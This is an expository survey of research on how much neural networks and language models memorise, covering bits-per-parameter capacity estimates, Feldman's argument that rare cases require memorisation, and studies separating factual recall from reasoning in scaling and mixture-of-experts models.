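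Morris and colleagues used random data to measure memorisation separately from generalisation. They generated sequences of 64 tokens, drawing each token at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Nothing in one sequence helps to predict another, so a model can encode a sequence in fewer bits only if it has memorised some of it. They trained GPT-style transformers for a million steps each, on data sets of many sizes. The models memorised small data sets completely. With larger ones, the total number of bits memorised rose until it reached a plateau.

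The height of the plateau was roughly proportional to the number of parameters. It averaged 3.51 bits per parameter for models trained in a 16-bit format (bf16) and 3.83 in a 32-bit format (fp32), and Morris and colleagues give 3.6 as their headline figure. A model with 6.86 million parameters stored 25.1 million bits in the 16-bit format, about as much information as 36,000 of the sequences contain. Doubling the length of every parameter raised capacity by only 9%, so most of the extra bits were not used for storage. These figures are lower bounds, because gradient descent may miss settings that would store more. When the researchers changed the length of the sequences or the size of the vocabulary, the same constant still predicted the amount memorised with an average error below 2%.

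### Capacity for facts

Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, measured knowledge instead of raw sequences. They invented up to 20 million people and gave each one a random birth date, birth city, university, subject and employer, then wrote the biographies in varied English sentences. Leaving out the name, a person carries 47.6 bits. The total stored, per parameter, is

$$R=\frac{N\log_2\!\big(N_0/e^{\,p_1}\big)+N\log_2\!\big(S_0/e^{\,p_2}\big)}{P}$$

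Here N is the number of people, N₀ the number of possible names (160 million) and S₀ the number of possible combinations of attributes. P is the number of parameters, and p₁ and p₂ are the model's losses on the names and on the attributes. If the model predicts every attribute perfectly, p₂ is zero and all the information in the attributes is counted. Words such as "was born on" are not counted.

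After a model had been trained on each fact 1,000 times, R peaked at about 2 bits per parameter and never exceeded 2.3. This held for models from one million to half a billion parameters, whether deep or wide. The facts about ten million people, including their names, amount to about 516 million bits, so storing them takes a model with roughly 260 million parameters. After some further training on questions and answers, the models could also use the stored facts to give a person's birthday when asked.

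The figure is 2 bits here and 3.6 for random tokens partly because the two studies count different things. Morris and colleagues count every token, while Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences around them. When every person had a single biography with fixed wording, the peak was slightly lower, which Allen-Zhu and Li attribute to capacity spent on sentence structure. Training length also differs. In the random-token study, a million steps with 2,048 sequences each present every sequence in a set of 36,000 more than 50,000 times, compared with 1,000 times for each biography.

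Length of training is probably not the main reason. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained small transformers on random facts that were not written as sentences, such as "entity 12, relation 2, entity 845", and showed them each fact up to 40,000 times. They still measured 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter on their larger data sets. However, their standard was stricter than that of the other two studies, since a model passed only if it got every fact right.

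In the same experiment, the transformer looks more efficient than the networks in earlier studies only if one leaves out the embedding table, which gives every entity its own list of trained numbers. Basareh and colleagues stress that the width a transformer needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of facts, compared with proportional growth in earlier studies. For 49,920 facts, the attention and feed-forward parts had just 4,617 parameters. At 32 bits each, these can hold at most 148,000 bits, but the facts contain about 700,000. Most of the information must therefore have been in the embedding table, which made up 99% of all parameters at that size.

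### What makes the constant vary

Three other studies from 2026 used random data but trained or scored their models differently. In *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, Song and Ye (2026) trained tiny transformers to learn random labels for random inputs. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) used random strings of 100 binary digits, with some strings appearing far more often than others. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) repeated the random-token measurement for adapters, which are small sets of new weights that developers train on top of a frozen model.

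| Study | What counts as stored | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues, whole model trained | bits saved on all tokens | 3.95 |
| Morris and colleagues, 32-bit | bits saved on all tokens | 3.83 |
| Morris and colleagues, 16-bit | bits saved on all tokens | 3.51 |
| Tan and colleagues, adapters | bits saved on all tokens | 2.0–3.4 |
| Basareh and colleagues, larger data sets | facts, if the model gets all of them right | 2.04–2.19 |
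| Allen-Zhu and Li, 1,000 exposures | bits saved on names and attributes | about 2 |
| Allen-Zhu and Li, 100 exposures | bits saved on names and attributes | about 1 |
| Song and Ye | bits saved on labels | 0.785 |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 100 bits per string recalled with 90% accuracy | 0.5–1 |

Training time has a large effect. Allen-Zhu and Li's figure doubled between 100 and 1,000 exposures, and Tan and colleagues' fully trained model rose from 3.04 bits after 16,000 steps to 3.95 after 256,000. By the end, each doubling of training time added only a few per cent.

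Training settings also matter. When Basareh and colleagues tuned only the learning rate and batch size, as earlier researchers had, the number of parameters outside the embedding table had to grow faster than the number of facts. Song and Ye trained with dropout and strong weight decay, which hinder memorisation, and scored one label per example. Both choices probably lowered their figure, although they didn't test them separately. The figure applies to their models and settings, so it doesn't contradict the 3.6.

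Tan and colleagues held the number of parameters almost constant and varied their position in the network. An adapter on the feed-forward parts of a small model stored 3.06 bits per parameter, and one on the attention parts stored 2.03. An adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored only 0.71, because the network's output layer was so weak that no token could reach a probability above about 2%. After they added a single trainable number to scale up the outputs, the adapter stored 3.23 bits per parameter, slightly more than on a trained network, so the low figure was not evidence that storage depends on features from earlier training.

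Allen-Zhu and Li found that some large changes in design had little effect on capacity. With 1,000 exposures, a model without any feed-forward parts stored as much per parameter as a standard one, though with 100 exposures it stored less. A mixture-of-experts model with 32 experts used 8.8% of its parameters for each token, but its capacity per parameter was lower by a factor of only 1.3. Reducing each parameter to 8 bits after training did not reduce capacity, so the models stored about a quarter of what 8-bit numbers can hold. At 4 bits, capacity fell to 0.7 bits per parameter.

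Capacity therefore varies, but well-trained transformers usually store between 2 and 4 bits per parameter. Li (2026) cites this range in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* as a reason to expect factual recall can indicate the size of models whose makers don't disclose it, but bases the estimates on the scores of open models of known size.

### Capacity against the size of the training text

Morris and colleagues apply these figures to a language model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. They estimate the training text at about 7 terabytes, nearly 2,000 times as much. Compression wouldn't close the gap, because 7 terabytes is already less than 4 bits per token, and the model can store only about 0.002 bits per token. Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token for Llama 3 70B is consistent with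 counting 16 bits for every parameter. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the figure falls to less than 0.02.

No model of this kind can contain its training text, so it must predict most of that text from general patterns. But 3.6 gigabytes can hold a lot of selected material. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together contain fewer than 14 billion bits of knowledge, which a model with 7 billion parameters could hold at 2 bits per parameter. That estimate is a rough guess from word counts, and it assumes that every fact appears often enough in training for the model to store it.

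Repetition and the surrounding data both influence which facts a network stores. Allen-Zhu and Li mixed their biographies with junk, using seven tokens of junk for every token of useful text. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the amount of useful knowledge stored fell by a factor of 20. It fell by only a factor of 2 when they put a special marker in front of every useful text, much as a web address might identify a reliable site. More exposures to each useful fact also made the drop smaller.

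Models also memorise much more of a distinctive text than of an average one. Morris and colleagues trained a model with 20 million parameters on more deduplicated web text than it could store. It typically memorised the passages with the rarest words most, and many of these were in Japanese, Chinese or Hebrew, although the collection was mostly English. The model could reproduce one Japanese passage in full from its first token. From their smaller models, they also derived a formula for how reliably the loss on a text shows whether it was in the training set. The formula predicted the results fairly well for models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For current language models, which have enormous training sets, it predicts that this test does no better than guessing on an average passage.

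The number of exposures needed to store a fact also varies. Nguyen and colleagues trained models on one set of random strings and then replaced it with a new set. Accuracy fell to chance at once, but the models learned the new strings much faster than the first. The largest one-layer model memorised some of them after a single presentation. Random strings share no content, so the models must have learned a general skill for storing strings. If large language models learn the same skill, they need fewer than 1,000 exposures per fact.

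### When the data exceed the capacity

Capacity may also explain double descent, in which a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network or its training set grows. Morris and colleagues kept the model fixed and enlarged the data set. Test loss rose as the information in the data approached the model's capacity, then fell rapidly once the information exceeded it. They suggest that a model stores examples one by one if it has enough room, and otherwise has to save space by using what the examples have in common.

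Their measurements on web text fit this account. As the data set grew, unintended memorisation increased and then declined, as general patterns replaced the details of single passages. With the largest data sets, the models correctly completed passages from the training set no more often than passages they had never seen, so the correct completions came from generalisation rather than memorisation.

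Morris and colleagues also say that "grokking" begins when capacity is full. Researchers first used that word for a delay within a single training run, in which a network gets its training examples right early on but starts to get new examples right only much later. Comparing separate runs on data sets of different sizes gives better evidence about double descent than about this delay.

Song and Ye studied the delay itself, using division in modular arithmetic, where numbers wrap around after reaching a prime p. For p = 113 there are 12,656 possible questions, and they trained models on half of them. Memorising those answers as if they were random would take about 43,300 bits, or some 55,000 parameters at 0.785 bits per parameter. Models with capacity well above this still generalised immediately, so grokking didn't start at the size where memorising the answers first becomes possible, which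 is where one might expect it to start.

The delay appeared only in larger models, and Song and Ye explain this as a race. They timed how long each model took to learn division, and how long it took to memorise an equal quantity of random labels. The second time depended mainly on f, the fraction of the model's capacity that the data would fill:

$$T_{\text{mem}}\approx 12\,e^{11.1f}$$

where T_mem is the number of passes through the data. This gives about 37 passes when the data would fill a tenth of the capacity, and about 3,100 when they would fill half. A small model therefore learns the rule before it can finish memorising, while a large one memorises first and learns the rule later. Across ten primes, the size at which the two times crossed had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the size at which consistent grokking began, though grokking began at about a third fewer parameters than the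 crossing point. Extrapolating the fitted curves, Song and Ye predicted that no model of any size would consistently grok for primes above about 168. They still found a few cases up to 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199.

A network can therefore generalise before it runs out of room. This is consistent with the Inception network's success with the true CIFAR10 labels, which it had ample room to store. A shortage of space may push a model towards general patterns when it would otherwise store examples, as in Morris and colleagues' runs, but a network will learn a general pattern without that pressure if it can do so quickly.

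Tan and colleagues found that such a task can use very little of the available capacity. They trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters to imitate the correct answers to 2,000 addition problems. At 2 bits per parameter, it could have held more than 4 million bits, but it stored only about 193 bits specific to those problems. With reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers instead of supplying them, it stored about 57. On another task, they hid random two-digit codes, which no rule could predict, among the training examples. The adapter trained by imitation stored 92% of the information in the codes. The one trained by reinforcement learning stored none of it, because it rarely guessed a code correctly and so received almost no reward for doing so.

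## Why accuracy on rare cases can require memorisation

Image classifiers typically get 95% to 100% of their training images right, even when they get only 50% to 80% of test images right. To do this, they must store labels they couldn't have predicted from the rest of the data, including some that are wrong. Measurements of capacity explain how networks can do this, but not whether it helps them. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, argued that it does, because when rare cases make up a large enough share of the data, a learner that doesn't memorise them can't come close to the best achievable accuracy.

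### Useful and useless rare cases look the same

Feldman treats each class as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs of birds, for example, show many species from many angles, close up, among leaves or against the sky. The subpopulations need not match categories that people would name. A few are common and many are rare, and the rare ones form the long tail of the data.

In a training set of n photographs, many subpopulations will appear only once. Suppose one photograph shows an owl from directly below. If about one in n photographs is like it, storing its label will help the learner label others of the same kind, and there may be enough subpopulations of this frequency for the gains to add up. If the true rate is one in 1,000n, the learner will practically never meet another, and storing the label is almost worthless. The learner can't tell from one photograph which rate is true, so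 it can be sure of keeping the useful labels only by storing the useless ones as well.

### The cost of each example not fitted

To put a number on this, Feldman reduces the problem to N subpopulations, each with a single correct label. Each subpopulation gets its frequency at random from a known list, so the learner knows how many rare ones to expect but not which they are. Call a training example a singleton if it is the only one from its subpopulation. For every learning algorithm 𝒜,

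$$\mathrm{err}(\mathcal{A}) \ge \mathrm{opt} + \tau_1\cdot\mathbb{E}\big[\text{number of singletons that } \mathcal{A} \text{ gets wrong}\big]$$

where err is the expected error rate on new data and opt is the lowest that any algorithm could achieve. The cost per example is

$$\tau_1=\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha^2(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}\big]}$$

where α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation. The probability that a subpopulation turns up exactly once in n draws is proportional to α(1−α)ⁿ⁻¹, so τ₁ is the average frequency of a subpopulation, given that it turned up once. If the trained model mislabels that subpopulation, it will be wrong every time the subpopulation comes up again, which adds τ₁ to the expected error. Fitting one subpopulation never forces a mistake on another in this model, so the costs add up, and the best strategy is to fit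 everything. The full theorem has similar terms for subpopulations that appear twice, three times and so on.

Feldman's example uses a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subpopulations and n = 50,000 training examples, a subpopulation seen once has an average frequency, τ₁, of about 0.47/n, roughly five times that of the rarest one (0.09/n). About 17% of the examples, or some 8,500, are singletons, meaning each is the only example from its subpopulation. Getting all of these subpopulations wrong would add 8,500 × 0.47/50,000, or 8 percentage points, to the error rate. A learner that guesses among ten classes gets a tenth of them right, which reduces the increase to the 7 points that Feldman reports. The best achievable error is about 15%, because many subpopulations never appear in training, so not memorising would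 raise the error by almost half.

So far this concerns fitting, which is not always memorisation. Feldman's measure of label memorisation makes the difference exact. For the i-th example in a training set S, it is

$$\mathrm{mem}(\mathcal{A},S,i)=p_{\text{with}}-p_{\text{without}}$$

The first term is the probability that the model gets the example's label right after training on all of S, and the second is the same probability after training on S without that example. Both probabilities are over the randomness of training, such as the starting parameters. If the other examples give no clue to the label and there are ten equally likely classes, the second probability is 0.1, so an example that the model always gets right after training on all of S has a score of 0.9. If the learner can infer the label from the other examples, the score is close to 0. The theory requires memorisation only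 for rare cases whose labels the learner can't infer, either because they follow no rule or because the rule is too hard to compute.

The classical bounds are a poor guide to how much a learner should memorise in this setting. They do not depend on the frequencies, so they must hold even if every singleton is a useless outlier. A learner that relied on them would store no singletons.

### When the cost vanishes

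The extra error from not memorising depends on there being many subpopulations with frequencies near 1/n. If there is a wide gap around that value, each subpopulation is either common enough to appear many times in the data or so rare that it hardly affects accuracy. Feldman proves that if all the rare ones have frequencies below 1/(2n²), ignoring every singleton adds at most 1/n to the error, which is 0.002 percentage points with 50,000 examples.

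More data per subpopulation also lowers the cost. Feldman calculated it for a learner that can't reach a memorisation score above 0.5, again with ten classes and Zipf frequencies:

| Subpopulations | Training examples | Lowest achievable error | Cost of limited memorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 50,000 | 1.8% | 1.5 points |
| 5,000 | 10,000 | 11.3% | 3.5 points |
| 25,000 | 50,000 | 10.7% | 3.1 points |

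If the first two rows describe two groups of people in one data set, the same limit on memorisation lowers accuracy more than twice as much for the smaller group. Feldman cites experiments in which private training and model compression had this effect.

Another condition for memorisation to help is that storing the label of one owl seen from below changes the predictions for other owls seen from below. Real images almost never recur exactly, so labelling a training image correctly does not by itself improve test accuracy. Feldman assumes this link between examples and scales the extra error from not memorising by the link's strength. The link exists for classifiers that copy the label of the nearest stored example when subpopulations form tight clusters, and Feldman proves it for certain linear classifiers. The argument for deep networks is by analogy with these cases.

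Some wrong labels are worth fitting too. For a singleton whose label might be wrong, Feldman multiplies τ₁ by the probability that the given label is correct minus the probability of the next most likely label. If these are 90% and 5%, not fitting the example still adds 85% as much expected error as it would if the label were certain. The learner can't tell right labels from the occasional wrong one, so it fits both. But if a mislabelled photograph belongs to a well-covered subpopulation, the other examples there reveal the mistake, and fitting it can reduce accuracy.

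Li, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, object that the theory and much of the work based on it lump valid but unusual examples together with noise. Their survey describes tests that might separate the two. For instance, networks trained separately tend to agree more on a valid rare example than on an outlier. No such test is possible in Feldman's simplest model, where a subpopulation has only a label and a count. With real images, a learner might be able to skip some of the noise, which would reduce useless memorisation, but it would still need to store the useful cases.

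### Measuring memorisation on images

The early evidence was indirect. Differentially private training limits how much any one example can affect the trained model, so it also limits memorisation. Feldman cites a private model that scored 82.7% on photographs of house numbers, while the same model trained without privacy scored 92.8%. The images that private models get wrong are mostly atypical. Still, Feldman expects better methods to close part of the gap, so the limit on memorisation does not account for all of it.

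Feldman and Zhang (2020) tested the theory in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Applying the definition exactly would mean retraining many times without each example, which would take millions of runs for a set of 50,000. They instead trained each network on a random 70% of the data, using 4,000 networks each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100, and 2,000 for ImageNet. With 4,000 networks, about 1,200 are trained without any given image. The difference in accuracy on that image between the networks trained with it and those trained without it estimates its memorisation score. The same comparison on test images estimates the influence of every training image on every test image.

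On ImageNet, about 32% of training images had scores of at least 0.3. Removing them all lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing an equal number at random lowered it by 2.6. These images therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, but only by 0.8 points. The comparison is also crude, because removing an image removes everything a network could learn from it, including patterns it shares with other images.

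Usynin and colleagues point out that a mislabelled image and a valuable rare one can have the same high memorisation score, and differ only in whether they help the model classify some test image. To find the useful images, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had a memorisation score of at least 0.25 and raised accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points.

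| | MNIST | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs found | 35 | 1,015 | 1,641 |
| Test images in those pairs | 33 | 888 | 1,462 |
| Share of the test set | 0.33% | 8.88% | 2.92% |
| Test images with a single strong influence | 31 | 774 | 1,298 |

Most of these test images depended strongly on only one training image, as the theory predicts for subpopulations that appear once. MNIST has few pairs because its digits vary little and each class has thousands of examples.

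Feldman and Zhang then removed the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, at most 1,015 out of 50,000. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, it fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost. This is much better evidence than the ImageNet removal. Nearly all of the loss was on the test images predicted to be affected, whereas accuracy would have fallen across the test set if the networks had mainly learned general patterns from the removed images.

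Some of the gain comes from how people assembled the datasets. Pairs with an influence above 0.4 were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same series, which are common in CIFAR-100. These pairs make up fewer than a fifth of the total, but each contributes more than a weaker pair. In most of the other pairs, the two photographs look very similar but come from different series, which is closer to the case the theory describes.

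The measured effect is real but modest. On CIFAR-100, where accuracy is 76%, about 2.5 points come from training images that measurably help the network classify particular test images. ImageNet networks lose only 3.4 points when trained without the most memorised third of their data. Most correct answers on these benchmarks therefore don't depend on having memorised any one example. The thresholds used to identify helpful images in CIFAR-100 exclude weaker influences, so 2.5 points probably understates the total benefit. The 7 points in the Zipf example are calculated for an idealised problem.

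As a shortcut, Feldman and Zhang also took the features of a network trained on all of CIFAR-100 and retrained only its last layer on random subsets. Only 38 images had memorisation scores above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained whole networks. In those features, the unusual images were evidently already close to others of their class, so the last layer had little left to memorise. In the experiment by Anagnostidis and colleagues, the final layers stored the random labels given to altered copies, so where a network stores labels depends on the task.

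### The same test on text

In *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, Zheng and Jiang (2022) repeated the removal experiment with DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model. They trained it further on three classification tasks: whether a film review is positive, whether one sentence follows from another, and what topic a question belongs to. They used an influence function instead of retraining thousands of models. This formula estimates, from a single trained model, how the model's confidence in an example's label would change if that example counted slightly less in training.

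For film reviews, removing the 30% of sentences with the highest memorisation scores lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The other two tasks showed the same pattern. The most memorised reviews were unusual. Positive phrases made up 35.8% of all phrases in the most memorised tenth of negative reviews, compared with 23.2% in negative reviews overall and 14.9% in the least memorised tenth. One of the top examples praises a film's "tremendous promise" before calling it a wreck, and the words that needed most memorisation suggested the wrong answer.

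In the sentence task, one highly memorised example required the model to accept that a man playing a keyboard is playing the piano. "Keyboard" and "piano" occurred together only twice in the training set, so the model had to learn this rare piece of word knowledge from one or two examples, much as it would learn a rare fact.

This extends the finding to text, but the test is weaker. Li and colleagues warn that influence functions become less accurate in deep networks, although Zheng and Jiang used theirs to reproduce the earlier pattern on images. DistilBERT had also already learned a great deal from its original training text, and these scores don't include any of that learning. All three tasks involve choosing a label, so they don't measure how much stored knowledge contributes when a model writes its own answer.

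### Combining rare items that never appeared together

In Feldman's account, a memorised example helps with new cases that resemble it. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025) show in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* that memorised examples can also help with cases that resemble nothing in the training set, if the model can combine what it has stored.

Their theory concerns a linear model in which each example contains a few features and its target is the sum of their values. Suppose the model has learned from many examples that two common features are worth 2 and 3. If a new example contains both of these plus a rare feature, and its target is 9, the rare feature must be worth 4. If the model learns in the same way that another rare feature is worth 1, it can predict that the two rare features add up to 5, although it has never seen them together. Zhou and colleagues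 prove that this works for most rare features, provided their frequencies fall steeply enough that few examples contain two of them. If the targets are noisy, the error grows with the number of rare features being combined.

Zhou and colleagues also tested neural networks, which had to predict the sum of the values of three images, mostly handwritten digits. Ten images were characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets. Each of these had a value from 0 to 9 and appeared exactly once in training, and every test input contained two of them. They trained each network without weight decay, so that it fitted the training data almost perfectly, and again with strong weight decay to discourage memorisation.

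| Network | Test loss, no weight decay | Test loss, strong weight decay |
|---|---|---|
| Reads each image separately, adds the results | 0.18 | 2.87 |
| Reads each image separately, combines them with a trained linear layer | 0.17 | 1.55 |
| Reads each image separately, combines them with a small two-layer network | 0.14 | 0.64 |
| Mixes all three images from the first layer | 22.97 | 23.65 |

Memorisation helped only the networks that read each image separately. The network that mixed the images from the start fitted its training data just as well but failed completely on new combinations, so storing the training data was not enough by itself. The researchers had built part of the ability to combine images into the other networks by keeping the images separate. The comparison also doesn't isolate memorisation, because strong weight decay shrinks every parameter and may do other damage.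 The test reused the same ten character images, so the networks had to recall those images but never had to recognise a new drawing of the same character.

Zhou and colleagues add that memorisation can hurt if a rare feature has a wrong label or coincides by chance with an unrelated one, because the model would carry the mistake into every combination. Even so, the experiment shows a case where a derived answer depends on stored items. A separate memory would have to supply such items in a form that the reasoning part can combine.

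### Learning a rule and storing exceptions in one model

A language model needs to learn both the rule that turns "jump" into "jumped" and the exception that turns "go" into "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) studies both requirements in a model simple enough to solve mathematically. The inputs are random lists of numbers. Most have labels that follow a hidden linear rule, and a fraction ε have random labels, which stand for facts. The learner isn't told which are which. It has to apply the rule to new inputs and recall the random labels when it sees those inputs again. The random labels are the same as label noise, except that the learner is also tested on recalling them.

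A linear model can't both learn the rule and memorise the facts. If it found the exact rule, it would get half of the facts wrong, and adjusting the strength of regularisation reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other.

Kernel methods have far more capacity. They predict from a weighted sum over all training examples, in which the similarity K(ρ) determines how much each example counts. The number ρ is 1 for two identical inputs and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Only two properties of the kernel affect the result:

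$$\mu_1^2=K'(0),\qquad \mu_\star^2=K(1)-K(0)-K'(0)$$

The first is the slope of K near zero, which lets many examples contribute a little to each new prediction and so carries the rule. The second is the extra similarity that an input has with itself. It acts almost entirely on exact matches, so it can correct the answer for a stored fact with little effect on anything else. For square loss, Farné and colleagues derive the best balance:

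$$\frac{\mu_\star^2}{\mu_1^2}=\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2}-1$$

This value is 0.94 when 10% of the examples are facts and 1.45 when 20% are, so more facts require a larger share of the second part. At the best balance, the model recalls every fact and learns the rule as well as any kernel can with this loss. In one case with 10% facts, it got the rule wrong on 20.84% of new inputs, compared with 20.08% for the best possible learner. With less of the second part, the model can learn the rule that well only by failing to recall some facts, while with more it still recalls them all but learns the rule less accurately.

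With these kernels and square loss, the error on new inputs falls in proportion to 1/√n as the amount of data, n, grows. The best possible learner's error falls in proportion to 1/n, so the relative gap between the two widens with more data. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the faster rate and still retain the facts.

They also built a version from CIFAR10 photographs, using cats and dogs for the rule and randomly labelled cars for the facts. With fixed kernels, doing better on one task still meant doing worse on the other. Neural networks that learned their own features largely avoided this trade-off, memorising the car labels while classifying new cats and dogs better.

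The facts in this model never help with the rule, unlike Feldman's rare cases, which help with others of their kind. The model is useful for the separation argument because it measures how much performance is lost by keeping both facts and rule in one network. In the worked example the loss is small, which counts against the idea that a network must give up its facts to learn rules well. But the example uses a simple linear rule that takes a single step to apply, so it doesn't settle whether stored facts interfere with longer chains of reasoning.

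### Supplying rare cases to a network that doesn't memorise

Feldman's bound applies to any procedure that turns training data into predictions. A program that keeps its examples in a database and copies the label of the closest one memorises them by Feldman's definition, because deleting an example changes the program's prediction for it. Under the theory, a system can therefore move rare cases into an external store, but it cannot leave them out altogether unless it can get them in some other way.

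More data can make some rare cases common, but a long tail always has rarer ones. Better inference can also reduce the need for storage, because the theory requires memorisation only where the learner can't infer the label. A network that had learned more about how birds look from different angles might recognise the owl without a stored example, but it could not infer the capital of France that way.

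The theory also implies that pruning a store by deleting odd-looking entries will remove useful cases along with useless ones, because the people pruning it can't tell them apart any more than a learner can. The system must also find the right entry when a new case is similar but not identical to the stored one. A store that responded only to exact repeats would still count as memorisation, but it would add almost nothing to accuracy on new photographs.

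## Which abilities depend on stored knowledge

If rare cases have to be stored, the next question is which of a language model's abilities depend on them. Naming the year a bridge opened does, but adding two numbers doesn't have to, although a model could store every two-digit sum. To tell such abilities apart, researchers have measured which ones improve as a model gets more parameters, and have altered familiar tasks so that a stored answer would be wrong.

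### Recall follows repetition in the training text

Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, used a program to search 2.1 terabytes of text and count how many training documents relate to a quiz question. For a question about Dante's birthplace, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. The count is rough. Of the 300 matched documents the researchers read, 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something relevant.

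BLOOM-176B, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered 25% of questions correctly when about ten documents were relevant and more than 55% when there were about 10,000. The models did worse on rare facts because they lacked those facts, not because the questions were harder. People who had the background text in front of them did best on questions about the rarest facts, and so did the GPT-Neo models, another open family, when their prompt included the right paragraph.

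To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters twice. Before the second run, they deleted every document relevant to a sample of questions, which was about 30% of the training text. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents. Both models did badly on questions that had few relevant documents to begin with.

Larger models recalled more. On questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. If that trend continued, a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy, though the paper's introduction gives the figure as 10¹⁵. The trend was fitted to models with at most 176 billion parameters, so neither figure is a reliable forecast, but both imply that learning rare facts through size alone would take far larger models. More web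 text would not help much either, because mostly the same facts were rare in five separately collected data sets. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) reports that failures on rare knowledge have persisted as models have grown.

### Experts help memory more than reasoning

A mixture-of-experts model can gain total parameters without gaining active parameters, the ones it uses for each token. In *Mixture of Parrots*, Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues (2024) used this to find out which tasks benefit from more total parameters and which from more active ones.

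Their memory test used a phone book of random five-letter names, each with a random eight-digit number. They trained models on books of 100,000 to 3 million entries and recorded the largest book for which a model gave at least 90% of the numbers correctly. In their reasoning test, the model received a list of the connections among 50 points and had to find the shortest route between two of them. Each test graph was one the model had not seen.

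The size of the phone book a model could memorise grew with its total parameters, even when only 2 of its 64 experts were used for each token. One model with 42 million active parameters beat an ordinary model with ten times as many. On the shortest-route task, extra experts helped little, and accuracy depended mainly on active parameters.

Jelassi and colleagues also proved a limit for the simpler problem of deciding whether a two-step route connects two given points. The model has to compare the points reachable from the start with the points that lead to the end. In a one-layer transformer, attention must pack what it gathers into a fixed-length list of numbers, and the experts work only on that list. If the length, called the model's width, is too small, information is lost before any expert can use it. The required width grows nearly in proportion to the number of points, however many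 experts there are. The proof covers only one-layer models, while real models have dozens of layers.

The same pattern appeared when they trained models on 65 billion tokens of ordinary text or mathematics. Scores on questions about the world depended on total parameters. On commonsense and mathematics benchmarks, mixture-of-experts models did worse than ordinary models of the same total size. But when the researchers compared models with equal perplexity, the two designs reasoned about equally well, and mixture-of-experts models did better only on factual questions. Adding experts therefore doesn't seem to damage reasoning, but it improves reasoning less per parameter than it improves memory.

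This separates factual recall from reasoning fairly well, but it doesn't show that reasoning is independent of storage. The number of active parameters determines both the computation per token and the width, and a wider ordinary model also stores more. The shortest-route result could just mean that this task needs a wide model.

### Knowledge favours parameters and code favours data

A developer with a fixed computing budget must choose between a larger model and more training text. The cost of training is roughly

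$$B \approx 6\,p\,t$$

where B is the number of arithmetic operations, p the number of parameters and t the number of training tokens. A budget of 6 × 10¹⁸ operations pays for 100 million parameters and 10 billion tokens, or for 200 million parameters and 5 billion tokens. If knowledge has to be stored item by item while reasoning consists of reusable rules, the two should favour different choices.

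Roberts, Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills*, tested whether factual questions and programming tasks call for different model sizes. They used 19 data sets, some with factual questions and some with programming tasks, and nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. At each budget they trained models of several sizes, ranging overall from 40 million to 8 billion parameters, and found the size that gave the lowest loss on the correct answers. The best size for factual questions was larger than the best size for predicting text in general, while the best size for code was smaller, with more training data.

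The training mix could have produced this result, since about 58% of the documents were rich in facts and only 20% contained code. Roberts and colleagues therefore varied the proportions. The best model size for code increased with the share of code in the mix, and the best size for factual questions increased with the share of factual text. At equal proportions, factual questions still needed more parameters than code. The best sizes were the same only when the mix held about 2.1 times as much code as factual text.

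They suggest that code compresses better than facts do. Consistent with this, benchmarks that include less common programming languages favoured larger models than benchmarks limited to Python did. The vocabulary and conventions of a rarely used language are themselves rare facts, so even a programming test partly measures stored knowledge.

Roberts and colleagues compared training mixes only at the smallest budget. They also used code as a stand-in for reasoning because they had no agreed definition of it, and other kinds of reasoning may behave differently. Their experiments support a difference in degree between knowledge and code, since both skills improved with the right combination of parameters and data.

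### Recent models reason better but don't know more for their size

If facts take up a fixed amount of space, better training methods should do little to improve factual recall in a model of a given size. Li tested this in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, first released in April 2026. The test has 1,400 questions that a model can't answer by reasoning, such as the founding year of a museum or the research field of a little-known computer scientist. Li sorted the questions into seven levels of obscurity, based on the smallest of several reference models that could answer each one.

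Across 93 open models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters, size explained 91% of the variation in scores. Each tenfold increase in parameters added about 15.9 percentage points, or a little under 5 per doubling. For mixture-of-experts models, total parameters explained 67% of the variation and active parameters 41%, which extends the phone-book result to models in use.
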